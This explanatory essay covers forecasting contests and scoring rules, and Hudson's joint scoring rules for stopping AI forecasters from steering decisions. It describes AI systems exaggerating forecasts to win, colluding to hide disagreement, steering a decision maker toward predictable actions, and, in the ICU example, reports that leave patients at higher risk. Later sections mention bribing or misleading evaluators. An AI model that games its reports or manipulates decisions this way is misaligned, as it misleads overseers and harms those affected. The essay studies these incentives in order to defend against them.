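With three entrants, the best forecaster may be unable to win with an honest forecast. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give the example of an event with a true chance of 50%. If the forecasters say 10%, 50% and 90%, one of the two extreme forecasts wins whether or not the event happens. The forecaster who says 50% is exactly right, but can win only by claiming certainty instead.

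*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes contests in which many forecasters share the same correct belief and only the winner gets a prize. Suppose ten forecasters know that an event has a 70% chance. In equilibrium, seven report 100% and three report 0%. Each has a 10% chance of winning, purely by luck, and none can do better by switching. The average report is 70%, but no individual report is informative.

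This extreme result requires the number of entrants to exceed 1 divided by the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. For ten independent coin tosses, that means more than 1,024 entrants. A field of 173 bots, as in Metaculus's spring tournament, would meet the condition for at most seven tosses.

Milder gaming happens in much longer contests. In 2017 the machine learning platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict American college basketball games, with 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner, Andrew Landgraf, as saying that he modelled the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. An AI system could do the same if its training rewarded it for placing well.

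### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest can end in only finitely many ways, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must do equally well. They therefore choose the winner partly by chance.

In their scheme, a lottery awards one point for each question. With two systems, the chance that A gets the point is

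1/2 + (A's score − B's score)/2,

where the score is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the Brier score achieves this. In the example from the start of this section, where A believes 70% and B reports 60%, A's chances are:

| A's report | If yes | If no | By A's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 53.5% | 43.5% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 57.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
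| 100% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 46.0% |

A does best by reporting honestly because its chance of winning the point rises in proportion to its score. This holds even if A is risk-averse, since there is only one prize and the only way to do better is to raise the chance of winning it.

The drawback is that A's better forecast helps it very little. If 70% is exactly right, A gets the point only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one question and two forecasters, no contest that rewards honest reporting can do better if it treats the entrants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favours the more accurate one.

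With several questions, the system that wins the most points takes the prize. Honesty remains strictly best if each system believes that neither the outcome of one question nor the rival's forecast on it gives information about another question. If the outcomes really are independent, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as questions are added.

The lottery needs many questions to identify the better forecaster reliably. Suppose the true chance of every event is 80%, and A says 80% while B says 60%. A wins each point 52% of the time and needs about 1,700 questions for a 95% chance of winning the contest. If both systems were honest anyway and the operator compared their total Brier scores, about 43 questions would be enough. The lottery requires roughly 40 times as many because it adds noise.

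When questions are related, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding the lottery on one question drawn at random. Forecasters then do best by reporting honestly, however the questions are related, but A's chance of winning stays at 52% even after thousands of questions.

One compromise is to accept nearly honest reports. In 2021, Frongillo and colleagues proposed using standard algorithms from online learning, which gradually shift probability towards whichever forecaster has done better. One version picks each system with probability proportional to e^(η × total score), where a smaller η makes the choice less sensitive to the score. With η = 0.2 on the Brier scale, if A believes 70% and B reports 60%, A's best report is between about 69% and 71%, however far A is ahead or behind. In the example of 80% against 60%, this rule reaches a 95% chance of picking A after about 390 questions.

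The lottery can't use the log score because the score has no lower limit, and rescaling can't give it one. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, no other honest contest can favour whichever forecaster has the better expected log score.

A lottery could use the log-ratio score if extreme forecasts were limited as they are on Metaculus, but the score would have to be divided by 691. In the same example, A would then win each point about 50.7% of the time and need around 15,400 questions instead of 1,700. The Brier score is therefore a better choice for an operator who wants a lottery.

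### Metaculus's squared prizes

Metaculus now divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions.

With only two entrants, the peer scores add up to zero, so one total is positive and the other negative unless they tie. The system that is ahead wins the whole prize fund, whether it leads by one point or a thousand.

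In a large field, the claim is reasonable for a strong forecaster. Let T be A's total from all the other questions and s its score on this one. The prize is then roughly proportional to

(T + s)² = T² + 2Ts + s².

A can't change T² with this forecast. The middle term is proportional to the score, so it rewards honesty. The last term rewards large scores, whether positive or negative, so it encourages exaggeration, but this effect is small if T is much larger than s.

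Suppose everyone else reports 60% and A believes 70%. If A has 1,000 points from other questions, its best report is 71.0%. If it has 500 points, its best report is 72.3%. If it has 100 points, its best report is the maximum, 99.9%. It would then gain 51 points if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, its total would be negative, but the prize can't fall below zero. Reporting 99.9% therefore raises A's expected prize by almost half compared with honestly reporting 70%.

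A mediocre forecaster has the most to gain from taking risks. If A has −40 points and reports 70%, its score stays below zero and it wins no prize even if the outcome is yes. Reporting 99.9% would instead raise its score to +11 if the outcome is yes.

The number of questions needed to make luck a small part of an entrant's squared total depends on the entrant's skill. Consider an entrant who averages 5 points per question, with a standard deviation of 40 on single questions. Its expected squared total is the square of its expected total plus the variance of the total, which is the part due to luck. After 100 independent questions, the square is 250,000 and the variance is 160,000, so luck contributes 39% of the sum. After 1,000 questions, it contributes 6%. For an entrant who averages zero, luck contributes the whole sum, however many questions there are. Correlated questions can raise luck's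 share because they increase the variance without adding to the expected total.

To limit administrative costs, Metaculus also stopped paying prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, and it gives that money to higher-scoring forecasters. Someone who expects to fall just short of the $50 minimum therefore has another reason to gamble.

### Betting different amounts

An operator can avoid rankings altogether by making payments proportional to score differences. Lambert and colleagues let each forecaster choose a stake before forecasting. Forecaster i gets back

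stake × (1 + own score − average score of all forecasters, weighted by stake),

with scores between 0 and 1. For two systems, the amount that changes hands is

[stake of A × stake of B / (sum of the stakes)] × (A's score − B's score).

In the interest rate example, suppose A forecasts an 80% chance of a cut, B forecasts 60%, and each stakes $10. B pays A 60 cents if the bank cuts, and A pays B $1.40 if it doesn't. If A stakes $30 and B still stakes $10, the payments rise to 90 cents and $2.10. Honest forecasting is still best because the stakes are fixed before the forecasts are made.

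Winnings are small compared with the stakes, and Lambert and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. Under their conditions, nobody can win more than the amount they staked, whereas a horse-racing bettor can win many times that. They also propose sharing the whole pot in proportion to stake times score, which removes the limit but no longer guarantees honesty.

Under their scheme, splitting a $10 stake among ten accounts that give the same forecast changes nobody's payout. This matters for AI systems, which are easy to copy. The peer score lacks this protection. If A competes against B and C and enters a second copy of itself, the two copies together gain or lose a third more than A would have alone, as if A had raised its stake.

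### Collusion

In a zero-sum scheme with two entrants, A and B can't gain jointly, but they can make the contest useless for comparing them by agreeing to submit the same forecasts.

This protection comes from paying the difference between the scores. If the operator instead paid each system its own Brier score, A and B could both report 70% instead of 80% and 60%, and their combined score would be 0.02 higher whatever happened. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) notes that any strictly proper rule applied to each expert separately allows a sure gain of this kind whenever the experts disagree.

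A zero-sum scheme has the same weakness when there is a third entrant. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that two or more forecasters who disagree can guarantee themselves a combined gain by coordinating their reports, as long as at least one forecaster is outside the group. Suppose A believes 80%, B believes 60%, and C reports 50%. If A and B both report about 71%, their combined peer score is 2.5 points higher than with honest reports, whether or not the bank cuts, and C's score is lower by the same amount.

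The 71% is the geometric mean of the two forecasts, rescaled as before. Under the Brier score, the colluders do best by both reporting the ordinary average, and their gain grows with the square of the difference between their beliefs. Chun and Shachter calculate that two forecasters who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much from both reporting 50% as two who believe 40% and 60%.

Lambert and colleagues had stated that their scheme encourages honesty in groups as well as individuals. That holds if the members of a group share the same belief, since they then agree on which reports have the highest expected score. Chun and Shachter's result applies to groups whose members disagree, including under Lambert and colleagues' scheme.

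Forecasters can collude without contacting each other. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects people's forecasts, pays them what those forecasts would have earned, and enters an average instead. The site makes a sure profit without knowing anything about the event. A company that enters several AI models could do the same. The contest operator would then see a false consensus and wouldn't learn how much the models disagree.

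*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* presents a strictly proper scheme that rules out such guaranteed gains, which Chun and Shachter had thought unlikely to be possible. A group's total reward depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average lowers the total under at least one outcome. But according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024), Neyman and Roughgarden, who devised the scheme, found that colluding experts can still raise the reward each of them expects. In a contest between two systems, the zero-sum payment is a simpler defence.

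### Keeping the better of two models

A developer who tests two finished models and keeps the one with the higher total score is also running a winner-takes-all contest. If winning played no part in either model's training, the contest does not distort their forecasts, and the remaining risk is that a model with exaggerated forecasts wins by luck.

Suppose each event has a true chance of 70%. A forecasts 70% every time and B forecasts 90%. On one question, B has a 70% chance of getting the higher log score. On ten independent questions, its chance is 15%, and on fifty it is 4%. But if the fifty questions all depend on the same event, B's chance is 70% again.

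The danger grows when the developer repeats the selection. Many developers make variants of a model, keep the best and make new variants from it. If each round uses only a few questions, this tends to favour exaggerated forecasts, even without any deliberate strategy to win.

Rewarding a model during training for beating its rival on each question is worse, because it turns every question into a separate contest. An honest forecast of 70% then earns no more reward on average than a report of 100%, and it can earn less if the rival's forecasts vary. A developer can avoid this by using the proper score itself as the training reward and comparing the finished models on a large set of new questions.

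Monroe and colleagues suggest that operators limit what a leaderboard reveals, since forecasters who know they are far ahead or behind have the most to gain by misreporting. They also conjecture that with enough questions, the forecaster with the highest total score will usually be the best one, even when entrants distort their reports. A developer may therefore choose the best model but still get distorted probabilities from it, and should check its calibration on questions that don't affect a prize or ranking before relying on its forecasts.

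## Scoring two systems whose forecasts influence decisions

So far we have assumed that a forecast does not affect the event it describes. If someone acts on the forecast, it can change the outcome, which researchers call performative prediction. Even a strictly proper score can then reward a system for making the outcome easier to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The system gets its best expected log score by reporting exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so the patient's risk of death stays at 90%. The expected score for that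 forecast is −0.44, compared with −1.03 for a forecast just above 70%.

Asking for a separate forecast for each action doesn't solve the problem, because the unit can only check the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose the system could correctly forecast a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If it reports both numbers, the unit provides extra care and the expected log score is −0.50. If it instead falsely reports a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds the care and never tests that forecast. The system is then scored only on its correct 90% forecast, and its expected score rises to −0.33.

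### Why one forecaster isn't enough

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in a 2010 paper on decision rules and decision markets. In their example, a decision maker has two possible actions. Suppose a company must choose between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. A single system forecasts both, the company chooses the project with the higher forecast, and the system receives its log score for that project.

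If the system is honest, the company takes the better project and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the system says that the better project has only a 20% chance, the company takes the worse one. The system's honest forecast of 25% for that project then has an expected score of

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

Any rule that treats success and failure alike has the same problem as the log score. As explained earlier, the best expected score at each true probability forms a curve that bends upwards. Under such a rule the curve is also symmetric, so its lowest point is at 50%, and an honest forecaster expects a higher score on the worse project than on the better one. Othman and Sandholm call a rule symmetric if it doesn't depend on which outcomes the decision maker wants. They proved that no symmetric rule can make honesty the best strategy for a single forecaster if the decision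 maker always takes the action that looks best.

One solution is to give every action some chance of being taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) divides the score by the probability with which the decision maker took the action. The paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to those least likely to be graded, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

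In the example, suppose the company takes the better-looking project 90% of the time and the other 10%. After the division, the expected score is the sum of the expected scores for both projects, regardless of which looks better. The expected score is −1.26 for honest forecasts and −1.48 for forecasts that understate the better project's chances, so honesty is again the best strategy.

The drawback is that the company takes the worse project one time in ten. It could reduce that to one time in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score by a thousand on those occasions, which makes the rewards very noisy. Chen and colleagues prove that a market with strict incentives for honesty must give every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people can't credibly promise to take a disastrous action because it was randomly selected, and that very small probabilities require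 very large amounts of training data.

### Two systems and the difference between their scores

Hudson's solution is to have two or more systems forecast the result of every action, then give each system its proper score on the action taken, minus the average score of the others on that action. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's scoring rule, applied to whichever action the decision maker chooses. With two systems and the log score, the result is the log-ratio score.

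If A and B both know the true probabilities and report them, their scores are equal whichever action is taken. Steering the decision toward an action whose outcome is easier or harder to predict changes both scores by the same amount, so the difference stays at zero and neither system gains.

The decision maker also needs a rule for when the systems disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker is optimistic and judges each action by the most favourable forecast any system gave it. The table applies this rule to the two projects, with scores multiplied by 100 as before.

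| Reports | Project taken | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | better | 0 |
| A says 20% for the better project, B is honest | better | −22.3 |
| A says 60% for the worse project, B is honest | worse | −25.3 |
| Both say 20% for the better project | worse | 0 |
| B says 20% for the better project, A is honest | better | +22.3 |

The fourth row shows why the rule has to be optimistic. Both systems have understated the better project's chances, so the company takes the worse one and each system scores zero. But A can score 22.3 points by reporting truthfully on the better project, because the company acts on the higher forecast. If the company acted on the lower forecast instead, it would ignore A's correction, and both systems could keep understating the better project's chances indefinitely.

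Hudson's main theorem is about equilibria, where no system can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. It has three parts:

- Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.
- In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen if they knew the true probabilities.
- In every equilibrium, all systems forecast that action honestly.

The proof starts from the fact that every system's expected score is zero in equilibrium. A system that reports truthfully on every action can't have an expected score below zero, because no rival's forecast can have a better expected score than a truthful one on any action. Since the scores add up to zero, no system's expected score can be above zero in equilibrium either.

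Suppose one system makes an action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an action whose forecast is inflated. Another system can report truthfully on that action without changing the decision, because the optimistic rule still follows the inflated forecast. That system's expected score would then be positive, which can't happen in equilibrium. Suppose instead that a system understates how good the best action is. A rival can get the decision maker to take that action by reporting truthfully on it. The rival's expected score would again be positive, so this misreport can't occur in equilibrium either.

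Rules other than the optimistic one also work. With two systems, a decision maker whose preferences meet a standard consistency condition can average the forecasts. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this condition. Averaging can fail with three or more systems, because one honest system may be unable to outweigh the others. The decision maker can also pick a system at random and follow its forecasts.

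Hudson also proves a converse, that a symmetric scoring rule can give these guarantees for every consistent set of preferences only if it is a proper score minus the average of the others' scores, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson's longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), adds that the theorem also requires honesty to be strictly best once the action is fixed, because an operator could otherwise change the scores for reports that never occur in equilibrium. Any symmetric, strictly proper score, including the Brier score, can serve as the starting point. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

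### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for the other actions. A system gains nothing by misreporting its forecasts for them, but it may lose nothing either. The only deterrent is that if a misreport is large enough, a rival can exploit it by getting the decision maker to take that action.

In the example, suppose A gives the worse project a 1% chance of success. B can forecast 51% for it, which makes it look better than the other project, so the company takes it. Under the log score, B then expects to beat A by about 46 points, because the score penalizes 1% much more than 51% when the true chance is 25%. A's forecast is therefore not stable. A would have to forecast at least about 8% to remove B's opportunity. Under the Brier score, even a forecast of 0% gives B no such opportunity, because B has to forecast more than 50%, which is farther from 25% than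 0% is. More generally, Hudson points out that the log score rules out some false forecasts of 0% that the Brier score allows.

A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for every action could take an action on which the systems disagree whenever there is one. In theory, this makes complete honesty the only equilibrium. But any small error in the forecasts creates a disagreement, so in practice the decision maker ends up taking an arbitrary action.

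A better option is to randomise among acceptable actions. Hudson shows that, under mild conditions on how the decision maker does this, all systems report honestly about every action that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the decision maker can give disastrous actions no chance, though they then learn only that those actions are too bad to consider, not exactly how bad they are. This method would be useful for training another model on the predicted results of its actions, because forecasts for actions nobody took still affect that training.

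The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If an action is just "launch the product", the forecasts may still influence the price the company sets, which would let the systems steer the outcome again. A detailed list can be very long, but the decision maker doesn't need a forecast for each item. They can split the list in half, ask what would happen if they chose from each half, and continue with the better half. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 actions. Hudson shows that the systems still have an incentive to be honest, because each can work out which action the later rounds would select.

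### Experiments with a simulated decision maker

Hudson tested the scheme in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and was more likely to take actions with a higher expected value.

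The models trained on the log score. Hudson deliberately let training adjust each forecast for its effect on the decision as well as its accuracy, which gave models a direct incentive to influence the decision. One group had no safeguard. In a second group, each model competed against an exact copy of itself. In a third, the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts of its network randomly switched off, so they differed slightly.

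Without a safeguard, models became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. With either form of competition, both kept improving, and the differences from the group without a safeguard were statistically significant.

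The damage built up during training. When a forecast for an action was inaccurate, the model could raise its score by making the decision maker avoid that action, which left little incentive to correct the forecast.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two kinds of competition with a simpler treatment that excluded a forecast's effect on the decision from training. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as the simpler treatment. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed steering faster and more completely, and gave the decision maker better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over the simpler treatment but not over competition against an exact copy.

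The formula for A's expected score explains why the exact copy and the simpler treatment gave such similar results:

sum over actions of (chance of the action) × (A's score − B's score).

A's report can change both the chance that each action is taken and the difference between the two systems' scores. If B is an exact copy of A, the score differences are all zero, so A gains nothing by changing the chances. Only the incentive to be accurate remains, as in the simpler treatment. If the forecasts differ slightly, a system gains when the decision maker takes the action on which its forecast is more accurate. Hudson suggests that this helps models to correct forecasts on which training would otherwise get stuck.

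The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts instead of combining them optimistically, replaced the log score with the Brier score, used more than two forecasts, trained the models on historical data first, or allowed only actions with above-median expected value. The last check matters because the simulated decision maker otherwise had some chance of choosing any action, whereas the main theorem is about one who always chooses the action that looks best.

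These experiments show that the score removes an incentive that Hudson built into the training, but not how often ordinary training would produce steering. Hudson's main concern is a more capable model that chooses its forecasts by working out which ones would score best. Training that doesn't directly reward steering might still produce such a model, and experiments with a small network in an artificial environment can't show whether it would.

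### When the systems know different things

The theorems' most demanding assumption, by far, is that every system has access to the true probabilities of every outcome under every action. If A has access to them and B doesn't, A's expected lead on an action is the divergence between the true probabilities and B's forecast, as in any other comparison. A therefore has an incentive to get the decision maker to take whichever action B is most wrong about.

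Suppose B has no information about the two projects and forecasts 50% for both, and the company averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%. The company takes the better project, and A scores zero because B's guess for that project happens to be right. If A forecasts 20% for the better project, its average falls to 35% and the company takes the worse one. A's expected score is then 13.1 points. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* explains why this happens in general. An uninformed rival's score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it from A's score leaves A with the same incentives as a system scored alone.

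The optimistic rule has a different weakness. It tends to select actions that one system overrates, and the other system gains points from the error. Suppose B is right about the better project but sincerely believes the worse one has a 60% chance. The company takes the worse project even if A reports honestly, and A expects to win 25.3 points. A could prevent the mistake by forecasting 61% for the better project, but it would then expect to lose about 2.5 points.

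Scoring a system against a fixed starting forecast causes the same problem, because the starting forecast is in effect a competing forecast that never changes. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The starting forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but gives solar only a one-third chance.

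If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert's expected reward is zero because the expert hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the expert knows is the worse investment. The expert is then rewarded for having corrected the forecast for solar, with an expected gain of 2/9 on the version of the Brier score used in this example.

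A system can be scored by how much it improves on a baseline, such as a market price or an older model's forecast. Subtracting the baseline's score is harmless when the forecasts don't affect the event. But if people choose actions partly based on the forecasts, the baseline's errors can differ between actions, and a system can raise its score by steering people towards actions where those errors are larger.

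Hudson's preferred remedy for unequal information is to use two copies of the same model, which have the same information. This works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will always match its own report has no incentive to report honestly, just as A has none when B copies its forecast. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that a model treats the other copy's report as fixed.

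Different models of similar ability might also have similar beliefs. A would then gain little from steering the decision and would have to guess where B is wrong. Hudson considers this at best a stopgap and doesn't expect it to hold for very powerful models.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule that would work with private information, and now doubts that one exists. The problem is that a system is scored on an action only if the decision maker takes it, and the decision maker's choice reveals something about the other system's forecast. The system therefore scores best by reporting its belief given that the decision maker takes the action, which may differ from its earlier belief.

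*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* conjectures that systems could reach a shared, better-informed belief by repeatedly publishing forecasts and learning from each other's. The paper doesn't prove this, and a proof would have to rule out early forecasts designed to mislead the rival into a larger mistake later.

Hudson reports on the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, that giving the systems different information made no difference in the toy experiments. This is only mildly reassuring, because two forecasts from the same network with different parts switched off differ more or less at random. Two AI systems with different training data or search tools can have lasting advantages on particular subjects, and could learn to exploit them.

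The scheme also assumes that systems care only about their scores and can affect the world only through their forecasts. A system that wants a particular project to go ahead may accept a lower score to make that happen. One that can act in other ways could make its own forecast come true. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader imagines a forecaster who bribes the leading candidate in an election to withdraw and then bets on the opponent. Hudson replies that by default a predictive model can only predict. This doesn't apply to AI agents that can also send messages or place trades.

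### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A forecast can affect the outcome even when nobody is choosing from a list of actions. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money. Suppose a forecast of 95% would cause enough withdrawals to make the chance of failure 95%, while a forecast of 10% would keep it at 10%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but a system scored alone would have an incentive to publish 95%, because its expected log score would be −0.20 instead of −0.33.

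*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* analyses a contest in which A publishes its forecast and B sees it before submitting a hidden forecast. If people's reactions to A's forecast make it inaccurate, B can work out the new probability and beat A. So A has to publish a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, if one exists. B then reports the same probability and both score zero, whether that probability is 95% or 10%.

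This removes A's reason to prefer the bank's collapse, but gives it no reason to prefer the bank's survival. Hudson calls it a second-best solution. It also requires the operator to decide in advance whose forecast to publish. If the operator instead picks at random from forecasts the systems have already made, an accurate forecast may no longer be an equilibrium. In the intensive care example, no forecast stays accurate after publication, so asking about each action is the only one of these approaches that can work.

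### Paying for good results instead

A decision maker can avoid the whole contest by giving a single expert a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, analyse schemes in which the expert recommends an action and states how valuable its result will be on average. In one simple version, the expert states an expected value m, the result turns out to be worth y, and the expert receives

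m × y − m²/2.

This is like buying m shares in the project for a total price of m²/2. If the true expected value is v, the expert's expected reward is mv − m²/2, which reaches its maximum of v²/2 when m = v. As long as the values are positive, an action with a higher expected value brings a higher expected reward, so the expert wants to recommend the best one.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0 for the two projects. An honest expert who recommends the better project expects a score of 0.125, while one who recommends the worse project expects at most 0.031. A single forecaster is enough because this rule rewards success and so is not symmetric, which means Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result doesn't apply.

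However, the expert then has no strict incentive to reveal anything beyond the best action and its expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any reward for accuracy about other details would distort the recommendation. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects a score of 1/4 from the first action and 1 from the second, and would therefore recommend the bad one. On a yes/no question, nothing is lost, because the expected value already determines the probability. A company that also wants to know the risk of a large loss couldn't rely on this kind of reward alone.

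Hudson mainly objects that the decision maker has to put a value on the result. If they write down a formula beforehand, it may leave out something important. If they judge the result afterwards, a powerful system could raise its reward by bribing, threatening or misleading them. The result might also change what they want or prevent them from reporting it. With Hudson's scheme, they only need to know which outcome occurred.

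Defenders of payment by results reply that the decision maker has to value only the outcome that happens, whereas Hudson's scheme requires comparing whole probability distributions over outcomes, most of which will never occur. For a realistic decision these distributions are enormous, and a system could learn to make a bad one look attractive. Hudson answers that a person who sees the possible consequences before choosing is safer than one who hands the choice to a system that maximises a stated value. But the decision maker can also ask a single expert paid by results for a full distribution for each action, so the zero-sum scheme isn't the only one with this advantage.

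Another alternative is to have one system recommend an action and the other forecast its consequences. The first is rewarded according to the value of the result, and the second receives a proper score. The second system can't influence the recommendation if it forecasts only after the first has committed to one. The decision maker gets a full forecast for the recommended action, and the two systems don't need to know the same things. Someone must still value the result, and the arrangement works only for decision makers who want the highest expected value. Hudson's scheme also covers people with other preferences, such as someone who ranks actions mainly by their worst plausible result.

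Rewarding a system for the result itself is simpler than Hudson's scheme and doesn't depend on equal knowledge, but it requires a clear measure of the result that the system can't tamper with, such as a project's profit. Hudson's scheme is more attractive when nobody can write down or safely report the result's value, and the operator can run two copies of one model. For two different AI systems with different information, neither the theorems nor the toy experiments guarantee that scoring the difference will prevent steering.
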